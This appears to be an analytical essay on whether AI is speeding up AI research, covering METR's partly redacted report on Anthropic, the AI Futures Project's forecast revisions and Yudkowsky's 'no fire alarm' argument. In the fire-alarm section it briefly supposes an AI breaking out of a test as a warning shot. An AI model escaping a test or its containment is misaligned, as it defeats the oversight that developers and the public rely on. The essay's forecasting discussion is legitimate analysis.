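The main measurement was AECI growth, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) and had helped to shorten Lifland's timeline. If that's right, Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

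The confidence interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which is normal for a ratio with an uncertain denominator. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend off METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. An earlier rate of 18 would lower the ratio to 1.6, and a rate of 12 would raise it to 2.4. The old trend is a large source of uncertainty here, as it was in the invented example.

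The interval also doesn't account for some of the analyst's choices. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. If METR chose October 2025 because the scores turned upwards there, the published interval is somewhat too narrow for that reason too. Still, 80,000 Hours reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that nearly all the alternative analyses gave a figure of around two, so only a fairly unusual set of choices would make the speed-up disappear.

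### What the unreleased models added

Three of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that their codenames were Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. These scores matter more than three points usually would because they are the latest in the series. Without them, a sceptic could say that the Mythos model was a one-off jump and that progress before and after it was at the old rate.

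The sceptic had some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), Zvi says a single jump is a valid reading of the public models, though he never believed it. He thinks that reading fails once the internal models are included. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

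A one-off jump may still account for part of the increase. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together and got a speed-up of 1.63. This rises to 1.69 if the slope changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to make use of it.

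By a rough calculation, these figures differ in how much of Anthropic's gain they treat as a jump. Anthropic gained 29 points a year instead of 15, about 14 more than its old trend predicted. If 5.8 of those points were a jump, the rest is a speed-up of about 1.55. To get Ord's 1.4, the jump has to be about eight points. But the old trend's slope already includes whatever bigger training runs added in that period, so removing a jump only from the new period underestimates the speed-up. METR was also confident that the scaling of training compute had not accelerated. Mythos may therefore have been no larger than the old compute trend predicted, which weakens the case for removing the whole jump. A speed-up of 1.4 is possible, but it's probably closer to the bottom of the plausible range than to the middle.

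### Did AI cause it?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. With a total speed-up of 1.9, AI contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times its old rate without AI. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18), close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred.

METR was much surer that computing power had not caused the speed-up in scores, because the amount Anthropic uses to train models was growing no faster than before. METR also found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It held this view tentatively, since its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

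Ruling out training compute as the cause leaves other possible explanations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. This needn't contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, so readers know only that it was a "non-AI factor".

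The timing only partly supports the idea that AI contributed to the speed-up. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model needs time to affect the training of its successors, so Claude's new ability is unlikely to have caused an immediate rise. METR allows for this delay and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's share growing later. According to Anthropic's own figures, by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

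The staff surveys add little. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if this is accurate, it tells us little about overall progress. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at some of their work and no faster at the rest:

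| Share of the work that AI speeds up 12-fold | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.8 |

The same poll result is consistent with Ord's estimate, METR's estimate and an estimate well above METR's range. People are also poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and they now use AI to do some things they would never have attempted without it. METR called the surveys hard to interpret.

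### Was Anthropic only catching up?

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the comparison undervalues them. Naam favours a version of the first explanation and thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the frontier.

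*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the industry frontier's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. ECI scores show this pattern even without internal models. OpenAI's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and nobody credited it to AI coding assistants, which were too weak at the time. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same method a year later. Each company has doubled its pace once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original rate.

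This is the most serious challenge to METR's explanation because it also accounts for how long the speed-up has lasted. 80,000 Hours says that a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it continued. OpenAI's experience suggests that a breakthrough can have a lasting effect, since its rate of progress stayed high for about two years after 2024 without AI needing to do much of the research.

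It also fits the steady rise in the best public score. If AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere, that score should be rising faster than 14 points a year by now. But Anthropic may use AI in its research more effectively than its rivals do, and public scores lag behind internal ones by months. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested METR's conclusion against public data. 80,000 Hours reports that he had expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

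A late arrival of the 2024 speed-up explains the scores about as well as AI assistance does, on the published evidence alone. METR also saw much more evidence that it could not publish, which made its staff take the doubling more seriously. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this point in reply to Ord, saying that the graph of scores was never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic let it show. How much weight readers should give the unpublished evidence depends on how much they trust METR.

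### Tasks that a computer can grade

The AECI mostly consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on those could double in speed without doubling on vaguer work. By Naam's figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

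Part of the gap comes from different units. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI is still about threefold. A constant gap also can't show whether progress is accelerating, since two quantities can differ 33-fold and still double at the same rate.

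Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap grew from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks that AI could manage at OpenAI increased much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted. This counts against a general speed-up at OpenAI, though four months is short by the standards of the worked example. As researchers came to trust the models, they may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Anthropic, the company that METR studied, has not published comparable data.

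METR also lists ways the index could err in the other direction. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in AI's test scores has not sped up much, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so METR was right to limit its claim to well-specified tasks.

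### What would settle it?

Readers can't check most of METR's case because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic decided what to remove, though METR could disclose that material was missing and say whether its findings depended on it. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

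Anthropic's earlier public statement is a reason to look for numbers in that report. In August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, although the difference has consequences under the company's safety policy. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's latest filing for its stock market listing says the speed-up has now passed a factor of 2.

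Future scores could distinguish between the two main explanations even if the redactions stay. If Anthropic got the 2024 speed-up late, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year, just as OpenAI's scores followed a straight line after their break. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, and each better model adds to the effect, the line should bend upwards again. The difference matters because, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A second increase of 15 points a year would stand out from the scatter in three or four months, as in the worked example. Anthropic would see it first, in its unreleased models.

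## What does one team's year of published revisions show?

The AI Futures Project published five rounds of forecasts between April 2025 and November 2026, with reasons for each. Its authors' predicted dates moved years later during 2025, mostly because the project rebuilt its forecasting model. The dates then moved years earlier during 2026, increasingly because of new evidence, which eventually counted against one of the rebuilt model's assumptions.

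### The dates

Each date below is an author's own median, after any adjustment to the model's output. "AGI" here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 | |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
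| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone can show whether a forecaster changed his mind. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI date moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Between December and August, their dates for the Automated Coder moved at least two years earlier. Then, in less than three months, Kokotajlo's date for SAR moved at least a year earlier and Lifland's about three years. A reader who didn't check the milestones would see Kokotajlo's forecast go from 2028 in April 2025 to November 2027 in August 2026, and might think he had hardly changed his mind.

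The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The blog's author, who worked on the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

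### 2025: mostly a new model

In April 2025, the two versions of the team's forecasting model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. The December model, in which AI sped up research less in the early years, gave 2032. The AI Futures Project said improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Evidence also contributed to the revisions. Kokotajlo's forecast was already 2030 in November 2025, before the new model came out, because events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland had moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July, which the AI Futures Project attributes to corrections to the old model and to "downlift", meaning AI assistance that slows programmers down. Early results from the new model then moved his forecast to 2035.

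Even a forecaster can find it hard to tell which kind of reason changed his forecast. When Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed. But he suspected that it convinced him only because recent events, such as slower gains from pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), had already shaped his intuitions.

Both men also had to decide how far to trust the model. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. After the rebuild, he thought 2030 had been the better date. So he adjusted again in December, moving the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly because AI companies might run short of training data. Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than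 five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he mostly went with the model's later dates.

### April and August 2026: a mixture

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for the Automated Coder about 18 months earlier. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new test suite and added three new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work, and he lowered that to one year.

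A rough calculation separates the last two changes. The 80% time horizon was then about an hour and a half, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. With steady doubling:

| Doubling time | Time horizon required | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for 18 months of the 24-month reduction, and the lower requirement accounts for the other six. (If the requirement were lowered first, it would account for about nine.) In the team's actual model, growth speeds up, so its dates are earlier than these.

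Both changes combined new evidence with remodelling. New AI models had stayed on the fast trend, which was evidence about AI progress, but METR's new suite also showed a faster trend than the old one had, and the team had reanalysed existing data. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That was also new evidence, but it changed his view of what the time horizon measures, not of how fast it was growing.

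In August the team moved its dates by another six to eight months, which it described as a slight revision. The time horizon had been a weak basis for the forecast because nobody knew what value would correspond to an Automated Coder. The team therefore added two more methods, one based on coding uplift and one on the leading AI company's revenue. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder would need 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

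All three methods gave similar dates, which made the team somewhat more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the team might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

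### Grading AI 2027

The team also estimated, for each measurable prediction in its own scenario, how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario. In early 2026, it put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

To turn this into a date, the team used the pace rule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

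By August 2026 the estimated pace was 70–90%. Kokotajlo used about 75%, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. He gave this method little weight, so it moved his median only one month earlier.

The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI had sped up by the same proportion, because the team had removed the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the later grading. The 65% also depended on how the team averaged its results. In the first grading, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop them from dominating. A plain average would have given 75%.

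The average also hid large differences between measures. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80%, and a defender of the scenario replied that it had since overtaken the prediction. In August the team still found uplift far behind the other measures. The team explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's starting point, which made later progress look slower.

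In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In three months, the scenario had gone from far too fast to too slow on closely related measures. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly, but it's also likely that the earlier estimates were too low. Whether the scenario is too fast or too slow still depends on the measure, since the real tasks at OpenAI that Naam examined lengthened far more slowly than the scenario implied.

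### Filtering the simulations

The team's forecasting model runs many simulations. Each one draws a value for every uncertain input and produces a possible history of AI progress, including a date for SAR. In November the team used METR's findings to select among these histories:

1. Keep the August model and its ranges of inputs unchanged.
2. Look up how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026 in each simulated history.
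3. Keep the histories that match the team's estimate from METR's report, a speed-up of 1.7, and discard the rest.
4. Take the median SAR date of the histories that remain.

The result was February 2027. The method is Bayes' rule carried out by counting, as an invented set of 1,000 histories shows:

| AI-caused speed-up in November 2026 | Histories | Median date for SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1.1 | 700 | 2033 |
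| About 1.3 | 270 | 2029 |
| About 1.7 | 30 | early 2027 |

Before filtering, the overall median is in the early 2030s. After filtering it is early 2027, although no individual history has changed.

The team also tried a stricter filter, which kept only histories that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well. This made the forecast later because it removed the faster-growing histories. Most of the model's histories that reach 1.7 in November are below 1.2 in May and surge afterwards. Suppose the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, it doubled every 3.3 months, and a tenfold speed-up is about a year away. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.7 in the same period, it doubled every 2.1 months, and a tenfold speed-up is eight months away.

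Filtering on 1.7 alone also treats that figure as known, when METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A more careful method would weight each history by how probable METR's findings would be if that history were true. In the invented example, suppose the findings are five times as probable with a true speed-up of 1.7 as with 1.3, and rule out 1.1. The 30 fast histories then count as 150, against 270 in the middle group, so the median falls around 2028. The original forecast should still influence the result unless the measurement is very precise.

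Lifland and colleagues did not simply adopt February 2027. They also used several simpler methods, all of which gave later dates:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising amount of uplift that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
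| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they depend heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If its figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

### When a surprise counts against the model

Under the August model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. A forecaster can respond by moving to the model's fast histories, as the filter does, or by concluding that something is wrong with the model.

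How much more she should doubt the model depends on how much she trusted it before, and on whether a different model would have made the result more likely. Suppose she had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong about AI's contribution to research, and a 15% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up if it was. If the chance of that speed-up is 4% when the model is right, her probability that the model is badly wrong should rise from 20% to about 48%. If she had started at 5%, it would rise only to about 17%.

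One surprise of this size can also be bad luck. If a team checks 15 independent predictions, it has a 46% chance of seeing at least one result that its model gave only a 4% chance. But AI's effect on the pace of research is central to this model, and the team didn't pick it out afterwards from a long list of minor outputs. It is also close to the part that the team had made less optimistic in December. If METR is right, at least some of that correction was a mistake. Lifland had also moved his date later to allow for unknown errors, but the model's largest known error turned out to be in the other direction.

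This matters for the February date because the filter relies on the model's link between today's speed-up and SAR. If AI is more capable than the team thought, the fast histories may be a good guide. But the model may instead have underestimated how much a less capable AI can help. In that case, a speed-up of 1.7 would mark an earlier stage than the model assumes, and SAR would be further away.

The two explanations make different predictions about current systems. In the median filtered history, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research that support this, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet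 make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. Neither finding is conclusive, because the first covers only checkable tasks and most human researchers might also fail METR's standard. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

Until someone finds it, the filtered result deserves less weight than a forecast from a model that had predicted the speed-up. The simpler extrapolations don't share all of the model's assumptions, so they are better support for a date in 2027.

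### Were the November revisions late?

Other people revised their views in the same weeks. In 2022, Paul Christiano had put the chance of powerful AI by 2040 at 25%. He now saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this warning, which Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, gave in a personal capacity. The magazine calls a date this early an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Zvi also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who updated.

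These revisions are hard to combine because Christiano was talking about a catastrophe and Lifland about an AI researcher, and "a reasonable chance" is not a number. Many of the people also know each other and were reacting to the same report, so five revisions may provide little more evidence than one.

Zvi thought the updates went in the right direction but should have come months earlier. He put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he disagreed with the AI Futures Project more about when to update than about the forecast itself. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put it at 1.7. Anyone who believed Anthropic's estimates had little left to learn from METR's figure of 1.9. Zvi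 asked what people had expected METR to find.

The AI Futures Project couldn't have used the Opus 5.5 figure in August, because Anthropic didn't publish it until September. But the team already knew that people inside the companies were more optimistic than it was. In April it noted that researchers it respected kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the team expected, and said it gave such claims only limited weight.

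That caution is justified because a company preparing to sell shares may describe its progress favourably whether or not AI is speeding up its research, so its claim is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 30% chance. She thinks the company would announce one 90% of the time if it were real and 50% of the time if it weren't. The announcement raises her probability to about 44%. She expects outside investigators to confirm the claim 80% of the time if it's true and 20% if it's false. If they do confirm it, her probability should rise to about 75%, even though they are repeating a claim she has already heard.

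Zvi's question still applies to anyone who was sure what METR would say. If this forecaster had been 90% confident of a confirmation, the confirmation could have raised her estimate from 44% to at most 48%. But a confirmation wasn't certain. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Besides repeating the company's number, METR looked into the causes of the speed-up and compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This gave readers who had suspected exaggeration evidence of the opposite. Zvi is probably right that many forecasters should have updated in September, but a further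 update in November was reasonable.

### Leaning on one redacted report

The size of that further move depends on a report whose best evidence the public can't see. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who found too much missing, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Critics also worry that METR can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but METR still has no legal right of inspection like a bank examiner's.

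METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speed-up that the team's forecast relies on.

If Anthropic's total speed-up is 1.3, the lower end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.2. The team assumed that level for May under its stricter filter, so Anthropic would be at least six months behind the path that gave the November dates, and the result would have been much less surprising under the August model. A forecaster who shortened her timeline because of METR's report could show how much it depends on the speed-up by publishing the dates she would give for total speed-ups of 1.3, 2 and 3.

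## Why might there be no fire alarm for advanced AI?

People may not agree that advanced AI is near until it has arrived, because they can explain away every earlier sign and few want to be the first to look frightened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the other side of Christiano's Olympiad bet, argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). So far he has been right that no single AI result would settle whether advanced AI is near. But people's views have shifted more without such a result than he expected, and by September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slower development.

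A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, makes it common knowledge that a danger is near and that it is acceptable to act. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers each think AGI is five years away, but each assumes the other nine would laugh at the idea. None of them will say it first, so their shared belief doesn't become common knowledge. If they all said it in the same meeting, they could act together, even though they would have learned nothing new about AI itself.

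A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event that shows a danger, even if people disagree about what it means. An AI breaking out of a test is a warning shot. It becomes a fire alarm only if people agree on what it showed and know that they agree. A fire alarm needn't involve any harm, since an announcement by a trusted body could also create this shared agreement.

### The smoke-filled room

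Yudkowsky's first premise is that alarms work mostly by giving people permission to act. His evidence is an experiment that Latane and Darley (1968) reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students who had come for an interview about city life were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began coming through a wall vent. The researchers watched through one-way glass and stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of first noticing it. Some students were alone, some sat with two confederates told to stay calm and keep writing, and some sat with two other real participants.

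| In the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two passive confederates | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

The groups of three are the most interesting because nobody in them was acting. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, 98% of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³), but only three of the eight did. Small samples can't explain the gap. Even if the true rate for students who were alone was only 53%, the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, three or fewer of the eight groups would report the smoke only about once in 2,000 tries.

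The psychologist Dominic Abrams appears in a filmed rerun of the experiment. He told Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys, that the participants were real and that people were always slower when they weren't alone (Grace, 2021). Nobody wrote up the results, so this is only an anecdote.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which Fischer and colleagues think people recognise faster and more clearly as real. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were genuine participants rather than passive confederates, so the 10% figure probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary groups.

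Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, quotes a study of video footage from several countries in which bystanders usually intervened in real public conflicts. The more people were present, the more likely someone was to help. This is compatible with the smoke experiment, because a fight is obvious, whereas smoke might be steam. Evidence about AI timelines is ambiguous in much the same way as the smoke.

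### Why did they stay in their seats?

Yudkowsky argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, yet people find it easier to respond to the alarm. He concludes that people who see smoke hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish, even if their hesitation feels like doubt about the fire.

Latane and Darley favoured a different explanation, that people take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In interviews afterwards, the students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour and artificial smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. We would expect these answers if the others' calm had changed the students'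 beliefs, but embarrassed people might also invent such reasons and even believe them.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers is harder to explain by embarrassment. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe seizure, and nobody else listening could see what they did. Those who thought they were the only listener responded, on average, more than three times as fast as those who thought others could hear it too. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes one of Latane and Darley's explanations, diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group feel less responsible because they assume someone else will act.

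Other people's calm is sometimes reasonable evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a student would put the chance of a fire at 50% if she were alone. She sees two calm faces, and thinks a person is half as likely to look calm in a real fire as in a false alarm. Her odds of a fire fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and her probability falls to 20%. But if the other two are keeping their faces blank while they wait for her reaction, they would look calm either way. Their calm then isn't evidence about the fire, and she should stay at 50%. Psychologists call this kind of mutual misreading pluralistic ignorance, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) recounts about a hundred years of research on it.

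The explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who fears embarrassment needs permission to act. If she has misread her companions, she needs to hear what they really think. If everyone is waiting for somebody else to take responsibility, giving one person the job helps. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense mainly addresses the fear of embarrassment.

### Do experts see breakthroughs coming?

His second premise is that even the people who make a breakthrough often think it is decades away until shortly before it happens. His two main examples are weaker than they look.

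In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur himself recounted the remark in a 1908 speech to a French flying club, adding that he had avoided predictions ever since. It was a discouraged comment to his brother after a season of disappointing glider trials, so it doesn't tell us much about how well a careful forecaster could have done.

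Yudkowsky's other example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who by his account was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and ran the first one three years later. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance and sees it happen hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Fermi also changed his mind within weeks, when his own experiments and others' suggested that a chain reaction might work. Leo Szilard, who took part in the same conversation, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. At least one expert had therefore anticipated the development, but an outsider would have struggled to know that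 Szilard was the one to believe.

Two examples chosen because the breakthrough came early can't show how informative an expert's forecast of "fifty years" is. We would also need to know how often experts say this when the technology really is fifty years away. Yudkowsky claims that experts feel much the same in both cases, which would give their forecasts a likelihood ratio near one. That may be true, but he doesn't provide data to show it.

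A perfectly good forecaster could also get no warning. One reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the last one. This is the constant-chance forecast from earlier, in which the forecaster learns nothing by waiting. If AI breakthroughs were like that, the last year before AGI would feel like every other year.

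But AI progress has been more predictable than the roll of a die. Benchmark scores and time horizons have risen along trends that forecasters can extrapolate, if imperfectly. Expert opinion has moved too. In AI Impacts surveys, the date researchers gave for machines being able to do every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Yudkowsky had predicted that we would probably remain in the same state of uncertainty until very near the arrival of AGI, so either AGI is very near or that prediction was wrong. He also imagined sceptics objecting, shortly before AGI, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation, an objection that has already lost most of its force.

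His point about who knows what has held up better. The people who know the most determine when a breakthrough happens, but most opinions about its timing come from people who know much less. METR saw evidence at Anthropic that the public still can't see. Outsiders did at least learn that this evidence existed, whereas most people in Chicago didn't know about Fermi's secret reactor.

### The panel that fell silent

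Yudkowsky also argues that confident claims that AGI is far away usually aren't based on a model. He says AI researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels, and that it will feel just as hard as AGI gets closer, because people on the frontier always work on whatever is barely possible. Meanwhile, the tools keep improving. In 2017 he thought one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

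To make the point, he describes a conference panel on which most of the speakers had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with common sense. The second prediction held for the two years, but not much longer. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a score of 90% in *WinoGrande* (2019).

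The panel's silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thinks. Suppose AGI needs 20 separate abilities, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving within two years. A panellist couldn't safely rule out any one of them. But the chance that all 20 arrive is about one in a million, so she could be extremely confident that AGI won't arrive in that time. The abilities aren't really independent, since the same general progress brings several at once, so she should be much less confident than that. But she could still be right about AGI without knowing which ability will come next.

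### Signs that anyone can dispute

The third premise is that people won't agree on what any AI result means before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's main reason is that people don't know how much intelligence a task requires, and AI will tend to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty they most overestimated. An impressive result is therefore evidence both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than it looked, and sceptics can always emphasise the latter.

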